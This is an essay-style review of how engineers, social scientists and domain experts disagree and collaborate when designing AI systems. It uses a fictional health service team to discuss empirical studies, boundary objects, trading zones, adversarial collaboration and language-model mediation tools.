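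Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, is one of the few to separate disagreement about a question from disagreement about how to settle it. People may be unsure whether the law should require seat belts and still be sure that a vote is the right way to decide. If they also disagree about the vote, they need a method for settling that disagreement, and someone can dispute that method too. Robinson argues that designers who try to avoid every arbitrary choice face this kind of regress. She thinks existing ideas about where to stop are either too arbitrary or too hard to carry out, and offers her own strategy. In practice, designers usually stop when they have to send instructions to the raters.

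Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) argues that when reasonable people disagree morally, three leading methods don't give a controversial output enough justification or political legitimacy. The methods are crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Consulting more raters wouldn't solve the legitimacy problem if the raters had no say in how the developers used their replies.

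The team can at least find out how much its choice of method matters, as it could with rival analyses of the phone calls. It could put the daughter's question to a few hundred people, half of them older patients and half relatives, with and without the care home among the answers, and interview a dozen of them about their reasons. If X wins among older patients but loses among their children, someone has to decide whose view should count for more when the advice concerns the patient's own home. That decision has to come before the engineer fits a reward model to the combined total.

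## What studies of mixed AI teams have found

The health service team is fictional, and its members argue mostly about evidence. Real teams also have to consider deadlines, managers and careers, any of which can damage a joint project even if everyone on it trusts the same evidence.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how much each of these matters. They asked researchers in AI safety and AI ethics how useful they find studies with human participants, such as interviews, surveys and experiments on users, and what keeps them from doing more.

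### What researchers say holds them back

Of the 93 people who answered the survey, 32 did technical work, 26 were sociotechnical researchers (such as psychologists and specialists in how people use computers), 25 worked on governance and 10 on normative questions such as ethical theory. Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 of them.

The survey described four risks and asked people to use a five-point scale to rate methods for studying each one. Only some of the methods involved human participants. For human extinction, for example, one method was to interview teams that had deployed powerful AI systems, and another was to examine a model's inner workings. Sociotechnical researchers rated the human methods 0.74 points higher than the others. Technical researchers also rated the human methods higher, but by 0.42 points, a preference 0.32 points smaller (*p* = .017).

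The kind of risk mattered about as much as the researcher's field. The preference for human methods fell by 0.38 for less serious risks and by 0.33 for risks that lie in the future. The 0.74 seems to apply to a risk that is both serious and current. If so, the statistical model gives these estimates:

| Risk | Sociotechnical | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring (serious, current) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
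| Human extinction (serious, future) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Programmers losing their skills (less serious, current) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Languages dying out (less serious, future) | 0.03 | −0.29 |

The model assumes that the gap between the fields is the same for every risk, so the table can't show where they disagree most. But technical researchers apparently see more use for human studies when considering biased decisions than sociotechnical researchers do when considering dying languages.

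Every group also said it would value human studies more than it practises them. This result is less reliable because it compares answers to two different questions. One asked how often people do such studies, from "never" to "always", and the other asked how far they would include them, from "definitely not" to "definitely". Someone who would interview users for only some projects could answer "definitely" to the second question but not "always" to the first.

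Technical researchers collaborated across fields least, which fits the earlier co-authorship counts. But when people rated what had kept them from doing human studies, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), lack of time scored highest (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3), participants (1.8) and collaborators (1.7). All four scored higher than any barrier that Bo and colleagues class as epistemic, the highest of which was uncertainty about how to do such studies (1.6).

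That uncertainty reflects a gap in training more than a different standard of evidence. The item closest to a difference in standards, concern that human studies aren't robust or useful, scored only 1.2 overall. Technical and sociotechnical researchers each gave it 1.1.

The costs help explain these ratings. One researcher had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Someone who thought the study was worth a hundred such papers could still sensibly write the papers, because the same money would pay for more than 300 of them.

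These results count against the claim that epistemic divides are the main obstacle to joint work, but they don't refute it. People rated obstacles to doing human studies, not to building a system with colleagues from other fields. "Lack of time" can also conceal a judgement about evidence. An engineer who thinks interviews prove little will rarely set aside a month for them, and may sincerely give lack of time as the reason.

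Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the fields together, so the people most sceptical of human studies probably stayed away, and the real gap between technical and sociotechnical researchers may be wider than 0.32. The sample also included only seven people who worked in industry, and more than 90% of respondents were in North America or Europe.

In the interviews, researchers often criticized work in other fields. A governance researcher called some experiments on how people use AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and a technical researcher attacked the "obsession with a single metric". Other obstacles had little to do with evidence. Some junior researchers had supervisors who opposed human studies, and one theorist feared that colleagues would dismiss such studies as "'woman' research".

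Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include people superficially to make a study look valid. The health service would be doing this if it interviewed five patients after finishing its model, changed nothing, and advertised the model as "developed with patients". Bo and colleagues don't conclude that every project should include human participants. Requiring every project to consult people could easily encourage human-washing if nobody checks how well the researchers consult them.

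### What expert systems left out

A survey can't show what happens when specialists build something. Anthropologists began watching AI developers at work when expert systems were popular. These programs imitated a specialist by applying a large set of formal rules. To get the rules, "knowledge engineers", usually graduate students, interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into code.

Diana Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories. Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation* summarises her finding that they thought it was obvious what knowledge is. To them it consisted of rules in the expert's head, and a person either had it or didn't. Social scientists think that much knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it, and that much of the rest belongs to the organisation around them. They would therefore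 watch experts at work as well as interview them. For example, a nurse might tell an engineer that she visits heart patients whose weight is rising, but forget to mention that she also worries about unopened post on the doormat.

The engineers' view prevailed because they wrote the rules. Users often resisted the finished systems, even those that performed well in technical tests. The systems tended to fail badly on cases just outside their rules, which developers called falling off the "knowledge cliff". The developers considered this a purely technical problem, but Forsythe thought the developers' unspoken assumptions were partly responsible.

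Roy objects that Forsythe studied a narrow group, and that other AI researchers knew any way of representing knowledge leaves something out. He thinks the engineers' idea of knowledge came largely from their tools. If a program accepts only formal rules, the people who build it will probably start to think of knowledge as rules. This suggests that different software might have changed the engineers' minds faster than an argument about the nature of knowledge, though the omissions are no less serious.

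### Two models at one company

Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, followed two projects at a large American e-commerce company, where one of the researchers worked as a data scientist for six months. In the first, data scientists tried to predict which customers of a subsidiary would soon cancel its services. Their two models were about 20% and 30% accurate, far below the 80% or 90% a business analyst had hoped for.

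"Accuracy" here meant the share of customers flagged by the model who actually left. The subsidiary's technology chief cared more about not missing anyone who was about to leave. The chief said it would be "gold" to contact 2,700 customers a month if they included all 500 who were about to leave. The accuracy of that list would be 500/2,700, or about 19%, slightly worse than either model's.

The data scientists had a third aim and set up their models to meet it: to avoid flagging customers who were going to stay. They thought this would serve the company's other aims too. But if they ranked customers by risk and flagged fewer of them, they couldn't catch more of those who were leaving and would probably miss some, so their choice worked against the technology chief's first priority.

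The business analysts still agreed to a pilot, persuaded by a list of the customer characteristics to which the models gave most weight. Many were characteristics the business already focused on. This is weak evidence that the models worked. When an analyst asked why one expected characteristic ranked so low, the project manager suggested that the company might already be handling it so well that it no longer predicted which customers would leave. That is possible, but if expected and unexpected results are both taken as support for the models, the list doesn't test them.

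The second project concerned car loans for people with poor credit. Another subsidiary sold lenders the details of people who wanted these loans, and it wanted to know which of them lenders would accept. Its staff believed that anyone with a credit score above 500 was very likely to get a loan, so the data scientist built a model to predict whose score was above 500. The subsidiary had credit scores for only about 100,000 of a million people, and only as ranges. One range, 476 to 525, included scores on both sides of 500, so the data scientist deleted everyone in it. The data scientist reported an accuracy of 76%, but this figure did not measure how well the model handled borderline cases.

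The business team refused to run even a pilot because nobody could explain how the model reached its decisions. The data scientist had described the algorithm, but the business team found the explanation overwhelming. The director of data science admitted that he couldn't say why one person scored 0.9 and another 0.84, and proposed using a real-world test to decide. The business team prevailed, and the data scientist went back to work on the model.

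One group of business staff accepted a model with 30% accuracy, and another rejected one with 76%. The tasks were different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but in both cases the explanation seems to have mattered more to the staff than the accuracy. The data scientists and business staff had different standards of evidence. The data scientists would trust a model that passed a test, while the business staff wanted reasons before they would test it.

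Data scientists have more influence in some workplaces than in others. At this company, business staff hesitated to criticise them to the researcher, whom they saw as another data scientist, and said things like "your team did its best". *When Domains Collide* (2025) cites research on software teams in which data scientists had little authority, mostly did supporting tasks and constantly had to justify their work. Their training was presumably similar in both places, so their field can't explain the difference.

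### Data scientists study their critics

People can disagree about what counts as success even when they have no product to deliver. In *You Social Scientists Love Mind Games*, Moats and Seaver (2019) asked data scientists to analyse a collection of social scientists' criticism of data science. The data scientists were to use their own tools, such as topic modelling, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Moats and Seaver hoped to start a discussion of the criticism and the limits of the tools, and they report that the responses revealed tensions between the two fields' aims.

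Day (2022), in a summary also titled *You Social Scientists Love Mind Games*, describes how a data ethics reading group received the article. The group couldn't see how participants could have succeeded at the task, and suggested having them read and discuss the papers instead. But it thought the exercise might have been worthwhile if its purpose was to start a conversation. Members noted that social scientists like to leave questions open, whereas data scientists try to answer them. They wished Moats and Seaver had said more about the power imbalance between the fields.

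### Experts whose standard everyone accepted

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, describe a team whose members largely agreed about evidence. For 12 weeks in 2025, one of the researchers worked with three developers at an American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Consultants at the university already gave this advice in person, and the developers regarded the consultants' judgement as the best available standard.

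The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but gave up this plan because recording could have discouraged lecturers from speaking openly. Instead, they staged four consultations, which produced too little data and took a lot of editing. Next, they built a program that played a lecturer, and 18 experts typed advice to it. This yielded more than 130 conversations, still too few for training, so the developers generated 1,000 artificial ones in the same style. They ran out of time to check these before training the chatbot on them.

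The evaluation went much the same way. In three 90-minute workshops, pairs of experts revised the criteria for good advice that a second language model would use to rate the chatbot's answers. Some experts found it hard to remember that they were judging the criteria and not the chatbot. Experts sometimes disagreed with the second model's ratings, but they made only minor edits because they couldn't immediately see the effect of changing a criterion. The developers also asked experts to rate conversations themselves, but this proved too tedious. In the end, the developers and the second model did the rating.

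The developers wanted criteria that would distinguish their chatbot from a standard GPT model. If nearly every answer got a perfect score on a criterion, they suspected that the criterion wasn't important. This makes sense for comparing two models but not for deciding whether either is good enough. For example, confidentiality would still matter even if both models kept lecturers' problems confidential every time.

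The experts therefore helped to set the standard, but other people and a machine applied it. This was because expert judgement was slow and expensive and the experts were tired; nobody had argued that their judgement was poor evidence. Their work did shape the chatbot, so this wasn't human-washing, but a reader told only that "experts co-developed the criteria" could easily overestimate how much of the result the experts had checked.

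### Medicine, law and the humanities

Medical projects often have a similar problem. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025) reports a discussion among about 10 clinicians and 20 computer scientists. It says that the development of many clinical AI tools is driven mainly by the people who build the models, who choose a problem, build an accurate model, and often think only later about how clinicians will use it. By then the target and the data are hard to change. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), based on a project at a Canadian cancer registry, recommends involving clinical experts from the start. The advice is sensible, but it rests on one team's experience.

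*MEDebiaser* (2025), a study of AI that labels medical images, reports mistrust among both doctors and engineers. Doctors couldn't see how the model reached its conclusions and had no part in training it. Engineers worried that doctors were using it improperly and feeding it wrong information. The study identifies the lack of any joint review of the model as one of the main problems, and it introduces a system through which doctors can give the model feedback.

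Technical specialists sometimes defer to the experts they work with. *Lexplorer* (2026) describes how specialists in data visualisation built a tool for exploring legal documents. They set out to support the way legal experts already worked, not to ask whether it could be better, and later pushed the boundaries only "a little bit". They conclude that designers who defer to experts in this way tend to reinforce a field's existing methods, and they advise against relying on numbers to evaluate a tool in a field where so much depends on meaning.

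*Reciprocal Collaboration* (Cushing, Little and Osti, 2026) draws on earlier research to describe complaints from both sides of AI projects in the humanities. Humanities scholars say that technical researchers ask them for advice on ethics and borrow their terms, but give them little say in a project's direction. Computer scientists say that humanities projects treat them as a tool-building service and give them no chance to pursue questions that interest their own field. Each side thinks the other is in charge, and each may be right about some projects.

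### Four causes that look alike

If the health service's engineer leaves the ethnographer's interviews out of the model, an outsider can't tell why. The engineer may consider interviews poor evidence, or may have misunderstood what the ethnographer meant by "validating" the model. A manager may have told the engineer to leave them out. Or the engineer may need a publishable accuracy score by June. Each of these causes would produce the same model but need a different remedy.

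| Cause | Example from the studies | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Different standards | Business staff want reasons for a loan model's decisions, and data scientists want to test it | Evidence of the kind the other side asks for |
| Different vocabulary | Analysts misunderstand what "30% accuracy" measures | A definition with a worked example |
| Unequal power | Software teams give data scientists little say | Giving someone else the final decision |
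| Incentives | A supervisor wants benchmark results, so a student tries to slip in other work while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research | Time, money or credit for the neglected work |

A project can have several of these problems at once. The business team that rejected the loan model had trouble with the data scientist's language, but explaining the algorithm more clearly probably wouldn't have been enough, because the team wanted to know why the model made particular decisions.

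Researchers could begin to separate the causes of disagreement by asking team members privately, before any meeting, what evidence would convince them. If their answers differ, each person could try to restate a colleague's position until the colleague accepts the summary. If this resolves the disagreement, it was about vocabulary. If the disagreement remains, and nobody has anything to gain from their own answer, it is probably about standards. If the private answers agree but the team builds something that doesn't match them, the cause is more likely to be power or incentives. The teaching chatbot fits the last pattern, since the developers valued expert ratings but gave them up to save time.

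It also helps to compare groups with similar professional differences under different management. Cushing and colleagues describe research on merged museums, libraries and archives in Australia and New Zealand. Staff from different professions often came to respect one another's skills, but if managers had used a merger to cut jobs, staff were likely to retreat into their own disciplines. The threat to jobs was at least part of the cause, though an observer who arrived afterwards might have blamed a clash of professional cultures.

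Incentives are especially hard to judge from what people say. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, respondents rated worries about publication (1.0) and careers (0.9) among the lowest barriers. But a shortage of time partly reflects incentives, because researchers make time for work that gets them hired. Asking researchers to choose between a funded human study and a computational one, with equal credit for both, would reveal more about their incentives than asking them to rate barriers again.

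Researchers could go further by recruiting 80 teams, each with an engineer and an ethnographer, and giving them all the same patients' records and interviews. They would test three changes, randomly and separately assigning each to half the teams: providing a glossary, having the ethnographer instead of the engineer make the final decision, and adding an extra week of paid time. Each of the eight combinations would have ten teams, so researchers could test each change by comparing 40 teams with the other 40. The experiment would probably detect a change that raised the share of teams using the interviews from 50% to 80%, but it would usually miss a rise to 60%. Even a large experiment like this couldn't reproduce the effect of a supervisor who controls a student's career for five years.

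## Working together without full agreement

The engineer and the ethnographer on the health service team may never agree on what counts as good evidence of need, but they can still build something together. Star and Griesemer (1989) argue in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* that people don't need consensus to cooperate, in science or in any other work. Historians and sociologists have described several ways of cooperating without consensus, and each depends on conditions that the team may not meet.

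### Trading with little in common

Theoretical physicists, experimenters and instrument makers have separate journals and conferences, and often disagree about what would show that a particle exists. *Trading Zone*, by the historian Peter Galison, explains how they still cooperate by drawing on anthropologists' studies of peoples who trade without sharing a culture. Some peasants in southern Colombia believed that if a godparent hid a banknote in one hand during a baptism, the priest would baptise the note instead of the child, and the note would return to its owner after every purchase. The landowners who sold them eggs thought of money quite differently, but the sale went ahead because both sides accepted the note in exchange for the eggs.

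A trading zone is a setting, partly physical and partly symbolic, in which groups coordinate particular actions and beliefs while disagreeing about their wider meaning. Galison's main case is the wartime radar laboratory at MIT, founded in 1940, where physicists and electrical engineers worked at neighbouring desks. The physicists' equations for microwaves were too complicated for everyday design. Engineers were used to representing a complicated device, such as a loudspeaker, as a simple imaginary circuit that behaved the same way. The theorist Julian Schwinger learned to do this for microwave equipment, which produced a simplified jargon that neither group had used before.

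A trading zone can be much smaller. *Trading with the Enemy* (Galison, 2010) describes mathematicians who had struggled for decades to count the curves of various types in a certain geometric space. For one type, two Norwegian mathematicians got 2,682,549,425. String theorists, using methods the mathematicians found incomprehensible, got 317,206,375. The two groups had almost nothing else in common, but the mismatch showed that at least one of them had made a mistake. The Norwegians found an error in their computer program, and their corrected answer matched the physicists'. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

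Trade requires each side to want something from the other. The engineer could give the ethnographer a list of the patients the model is least certain about, and the ethnographer could report whether each one can get to a doctor without help. The engineer would treat the answer as another feature for the model, while the ethnographer would see it as a drastic summary of an afternoon's conversation. They need to agree only on when to record that a patient cannot get there without help.

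The exchange between the engineer and the ethnographer breaks down when they have to decide how much a "no" should count. The mathematicians and physicists could stop arguing once their numbers matched, because they were counting the same curves. The engineer and the ethnographer have no correct list of 500 patients to converge on. Trading zones can also disappear. After 1945, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped that a joint field called neutronics would flourish, but it more or less died out.

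### California as a shared object

Groups can also share a thing without developing a common language around it. Star and Griesemer call this a boundary object, something "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but robust enough for everyone to recognise it as the same thing.

They studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, studied how the environment limits where species live. He depended on amateur collectors who wanted to preserve California's wildlife, trappers who wanted money and a university that wanted prestige. California itself was a boundary object for these groups. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline of the state.

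Star and Griesemer call this type "coincident boundaries" and describe three others. A repository, such as the museum's collection, lets each group take what it wants. An ideal type, such as a species or a diagram in an atlas, is vague enough to fit many particular cases. A standardised form, like the one collectors filled in for each animal, carries the same information from one place to another.

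The museum also relied on strict methods. Collectors had to record the habitat and time of each capture in a standard notebook. The rules covered only how to collect, so collectors didn't have to learn any evolutionary theory. Trappers were harder to manage. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to persuade them to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull.

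The word "need" can be a boundary object while the team's plans are loose. The managers can put it in a funding bid, the psychologist can start drafting questions and the ethnographer can arrange interviews. Their agreement on "by need" was probably partly an agreement on wording, but it got four people with different aims to start work.

A boundary object is loosely defined in common use and precisely defined within each group. A target variable instead imposes one precise definition on everybody, so "need" can no longer serve as a boundary object once the engineer has to train a model. Star later noticed the same pattern, writing in a passage quoted in a blog post by Moore that administrators and regulators often try to standardise a boundary object over time. Star (2010) also complains in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* that many people who borrow the term notice only the flexibility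 and forget the movement back and forth between the loose common version and the precise local ones.

The team could share a repository instead of a word, with a file on each patient that holds medical records, questionnaire answers and interview notes. The files wouldn't help the team choose the target, but they would stay useful after the engineer had set it. The ethnographer could still look up why a low-ranked patient never sees a doctor.

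### Learning to talk like a specialist

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) return to the origins of interactional expertise, an idea they had introduced years earlier. Someone with interactional expertise can speak a field's language fluently but can't do its work. Collins and Evans call the ability to do the work contributory expertise.

The sociologist Harry Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, one of these physicists set seven questions, which Collins and another physicist answered separately. Nine specialists then read both sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell which were Collins's, and the other two thought he was the physicist. The test was small and involved no mathematics, so it showed only that Collins could discuss the field competently. Galison finds the argument persuasive within that limit, and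 thinks such fluency resembles the simplified language that specialists use with outsiders in a trading zone.

On the health service team, a psychologist who had spent a year among engineers would know that a "validation set" has nothing to do with construct validity, which would prevent some pointless arguments. CoLab's *Interactional Expertise* suggests the idea could also give standing to people who wouldn't otherwise count as experts. A patient who has discussed heart failure with specialists for twenty years might qualify.

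Becoming fluent in a field takes a long time, and fluency in one field doesn't settle a dispute among several. According to a review in American Scientist, Collins and Evans's account makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant to a problem, but fits less well when many specialties compete. A manager who learned to talk like an engineer might just become better at defending the engineer's target.

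### Making room for several ways of knowing

In *Epistemological Pluralism*, Miller, Baird and colleagues (2008) think that several ways of knowing may be valuable in a research project, and that accommodating them can help the project integrate its results better. They explain how projects go wrong with the adaptive cycle, an idea from ecology. A forest, for example, grows, locks up its resources in large trees, burns and then reorganises. Joint research can likewise accumulate a lot of solid work from its dominant disciplines but do too little to connect it with anything else.

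Miller and colleagues present two case studies, one of urban ecology and one of research on people and their environment in Alaska. They conclude that joint work suffers if researchers don't recognise and value one another's different ways of knowing. The cases illustrate this conclusion but can't show how often pluralism improves results. Pluralism also requires people to respect a method before they know whether its findings will suit them.

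This is one more reason for the health service to plan the interviews and the database work together from the start. But pluralism gives the team no rule for cases where the interviews and the records favour different patients.

### Putting assumptions on the table

The Toolbox project, which began at the University of Idaho in the mid-2000s, is designed to help research teams discover such differences early. Team members rate how far they agree with general statements about research, for example that it must be driven by a hypothesis or that it can be free of values. They discuss the statements with a facilitator for an hour or two and then rate them again. The health service's ethnographer would probably reject the statement about hypotheses, and the reasons might surprise the psychologist.

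Most of the evidence for the method comes from participants, who generally say that it helped them understand their colleagues. Changes in the ratings are hard to interpret. Two people may agree at first that "results must be replicable", then discover that one means rerunning the code and the other means recruiting new patients. Their second ratings could be further apart even though they now understand each other better. To find out whether the workshops improve research, someone would have to compare similar teams with and without them.

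Reciprocal collaboration, which Cushing and colleagues proposed in 2026, extends this kind of conversation over a whole project. They define it as a continuing process in which the partners write down their shared values and use these to direct decisions. It is meant to replace the "parachute" approach, in which an expert drops in to advise on one aspect and has no say in the rest. They recommend five practices:

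- explain jargon, including ordinary words such as "tool", which may mean a questionnaire to a social scientist and a piece of software to a programmer;
- discuss what each field counts as a new result, a useful output or an impact;
- work out over several rounds which research problems are most pressing;
- identify the values that matter in the particular use of AI;
- talk about personal habits and beliefs, since people from the same field also work differently.

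Written values can be useful if they are specific enough to rule out some choices. "We value fairness" would rule out almost nothing, but if the team wrote that no patient should lose a place because she can't reach a doctor, it would have a reason to reject past cost as a target.

Cushing and colleagues developed the approach partly from the history of collaboration between libraries, archives and museums. In one survey, between 46% and 73% of the staff, depending on their profession, said they collaborated with the other kinds of institution. The staff did not consider their roles similar and saw this as a reason to collaborate, because they expected to learn more. This is encouraging, but these professions already share a mission of giving the public access to knowledge. Cushing and colleagues describe their framework as work in progress and have not yet tried it on a series of projects.

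### Opponents who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and state in advance which results would count against them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who popularised the method, used it in a dispute about money and happiness. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the data together and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth or so of people, at around $100,000. The questions used in 2010 detected misery well but were poor at distinguishing happy people from very happy ones, so the dispute had largely been about what the measure captured.

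In a larger example, published in *Nature* in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integrated causal structure, which its supporters expect to find mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments. They showed 256 people clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity by three methods.

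| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about the picture? | The prefrontal cortex must carry it | The back of the brain is enough | Both regions carried some, but the prefrontal cortex lacked certain details, such as which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the picture stays on screen? | A burst of activity when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back that lasts as long as the picture | Lasting activity at the back, and generally no second burst |
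| Which regions synchronise? | Front and back, briefly | Regions at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Some synchrony between front and back, but no lasting synchrony at the back |

Each theory failed at least one test that its supporters had accepted, but neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory pointed to the lasting activity and suggested that the recordings might have been too sparse to detect the missing synchrony. Supporters of the workspace theory pointed to the information found at the front of the brain, and questioned whether viewers had been conscious enough of the picture's disappearance to produce a second burst. The joint test also didn't settle whether integrated information theory was worth testing. After the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

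Everyone can now see which predictions went wrong, and a supporter who explains one away has to do so in public, so it would be too harsh to call the project a failure. But it took about seven years, and a health service can't wait that long.

The team could run a smaller test. Suppose the ethnographer names 100 patients whom the model ranks low but who seem to be in trouble. The engineer expects about 10 of them to go into hospital within a year, and the ethnographer expects about 25. They agree that the ethnographer wins if 18 or more are admitted, and the engineer wins otherwise. If the patients' outcomes are independent, the engineer has only about a 1% chance of losing by bad luck when the true risk is 10%, and the ethnographer has about a 4% chance when it is 25%. The result would show whether the model misses people who are heading for hospital, but not whether the service should also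 help people who are merely lonely. The team should write down that limit beforehand so that the winner can't claim too much.

### Keeping a record of who disagrees

A team that has to proceed without agreement can still record its disagreements. POLYPHONY, the labelling scheme by Human and colleagues, is an ontology, which in computing means a formal vocabulary for describing things and the relations between them. It records who holds which belief, where they expressed it, what type of disagreement exists and how people have responded. The five possible responses are denying that there is a disagreement, staying as confident as before, becoming less confident, suspending judgement, and deferring to the other side. A label can apply to a single statement, a collection of statements or a whole ontology.

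Human and colleagues applied the scheme to OPENEED, a family of ontologies for data about human needs. *Ontology for Representing Human Needs* (2017) introduced OPENEED because information systems had no place for the concept of need, and people mostly assessed needs offline and by hand. Different modules of OPENEED represent different theories, so POLYPHONY can mark where the theories conflict. In plain words, an invented entry might read:

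- Belief 1: people generally satisfy needs in a fixed order. Source: Maslow.
- Belief 2: apart from the need to stay alive, needs have no fixed order. Source: Max-Neef.
- Type: genuine disagreement.
- Response: a planner who has read the survey of 123 countries becomes less confident in belief 1.

An engineer about to build Maslow's order into a model would find a warning in such an entry. However, somebody has to choose the label. If the engineer calls the dispute about home visits merely verbal and the ethnographer calls it deep, that disagreement should be recorded too.

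Human and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect authors to label everything themselves, and want AI to detect disagreements automatically. They imagine readers of a controversial Wikipedia article seeing which parts are in dispute, or asking for articles that oppose the one they have just read. Their paper reports a proof of concept without a user trial, so it doesn't show whether such labels help people make better decisions. Karge, in *Promoting Epistemic Disagreement in Digital Spaces* (2022), proposes studying how similar tools might help health authorities in a crisis, but has no results yet.

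### Language models as mediators and opponents

Some newer tools use language models to help people while they argue. In an experiment that Lisa Argyle and colleagues published in 2023, Americans who disagreed about gun control chatted online, and a model suggested more considerate wording to some of them before they sent their messages. According to the participants, the suggestions improved the conversations, but they did not change participants' views on gun policy.

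The Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind, is designed to help small groups find common ground. Members write down their opinions, a language model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, and the members rank and criticise the drafts so that the model can revise them. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and that groups were less divided afterwards. This result is useful for a group that wants a joint statement. But people may endorse a statement because it is vague, and the health service team already has a vague joint statement.

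*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers of AI tools for moral disagreement need to decide what the tools are for. Some chatbots try to move people towards the middle of a scale. If someone goes from 7 to 4 on immigration, they may have reconsidered, or they may just be tired or deferring to a chatbot that sounds confident. The most divisive questions may also have no principled middle position. The paper's prototype, CONSIDER, argues with people with the aim of helping them understand their values. It draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought that even a wrong opponent can help people understand why they believe what they do.

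A user of CONSIDER picks a topic such as abortion or war and narrows it to a concrete question. One AI agent asks what the user believes, why and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to correct. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent, with core values and points the opponent won't concede. A third argues with the user as that opponent, and further agents analyse the conversation. Because the profile is written before the argument starts, the opponent should be less likely to drift into agreeing with the user.

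Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and listed several risks in their seminar. Users might come to prefer arguing with a machine, adopt its wording as their own, treat the conversation as a contest, or become more entrenched in their views. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies users' values. In *Bridging the Divide*, Willis (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar tools could let people rehearse difficult arguments without the usual social consequences, and could point out when two people are reasoning from different frameworks. Willis doesn't regard such tools as a substitute for democratic dialogue.

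A junior ethnographer might well find it easier to practise on a simulated engineer than to challenge the real one in a meeting. But the simulation wouldn't show which fields in this particular database are unreliable, so the ethnographer would still have to talk to the real engineer.

### When the stronger field wins politely

A critic could say that all these methods help the stronger field get its way. For example, an engineer might attend the workshop, listen to everyone and record the objections, but still train the model on cost.

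Galison answers a version of this objection by pointing out that unequal groups still change each other. The physicists at the radar laboratory had far more prestige than the radio engineers and controlled the programme. Yet Schwinger adopted the engineers' habit of ignoring everything that didn't affect a device's output and used it after the war in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. Galison suspects that the engineers supplied the methods of calculation and the physicists supplied the terms, much as some linguists think a subordinate group often supplies the grammar of a mixed language.

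This shows that each group can influence the other, but not that the weaker group gets a fair share of the decisions. An engineer could learn a lot from the ethnographer's interviews and still choose the target without the ethnographer. Galison himself allows for an extreme case in which nearly everything comes from the stronger group.

Star and Griesemer say that a protocol is sure to fail if it merely imposes one group's vision on the rest. That is too optimistic as a general rule, since the commercial algorithm that predicted cost was in use for years. They also admit that their account has a managerial bias, because they tell the director's and the sponsor's stories much more fully than the collectors'. Some trappers may have seen the museum's cooperation with them differently.

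The critic is therefore right that good conversation isn't enough. It would help if the team wrote down, before any modelling, what each member could say that would change the design. For example, they could agree that if the ethnographer finds that more than a tenth of the lowest-ranked patients can't reach a doctor, the engineer must revise the target before launch. If nobody can name any finding of this kind, the interviews are human-washing. Someone outside the engineer's control, such as a manager who has to sign off the launch, also needs to enforce the condition.

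### When the talking has to stop

The opposite complaint is that people who respect every viewpoint never decide anything. Sometimes they can't combine their viewpoints however long they talk. Persson, Hornborg and colleagues (2018), in *Toward an alternative dialogue between the social and natural sciences*, contrast attempts to unify disciplines with pluralism. They warn that sustainability researchers often underrate how incompatible the natural and social sciences' assumptions about what exists can be, and so sometimes choose the wrong strategy. The health service team could have this problem if the engineer thinks need is a property of each patient and the ethnographer thinks it arises between a patient and the people around her. Another month of meetings may not produce a definition that satisfies both.

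One way to limit the problem may be to follow the groups at the Berkeley museum, who pooled only the parts of their work needed to keep the information coherent and otherwise left one another alone. The health service team can likewise work without a shared theory of need if it has a joint decision about the list, a date for making that decision, a person who decides if the team is still divided, and a date for reviewing the result.

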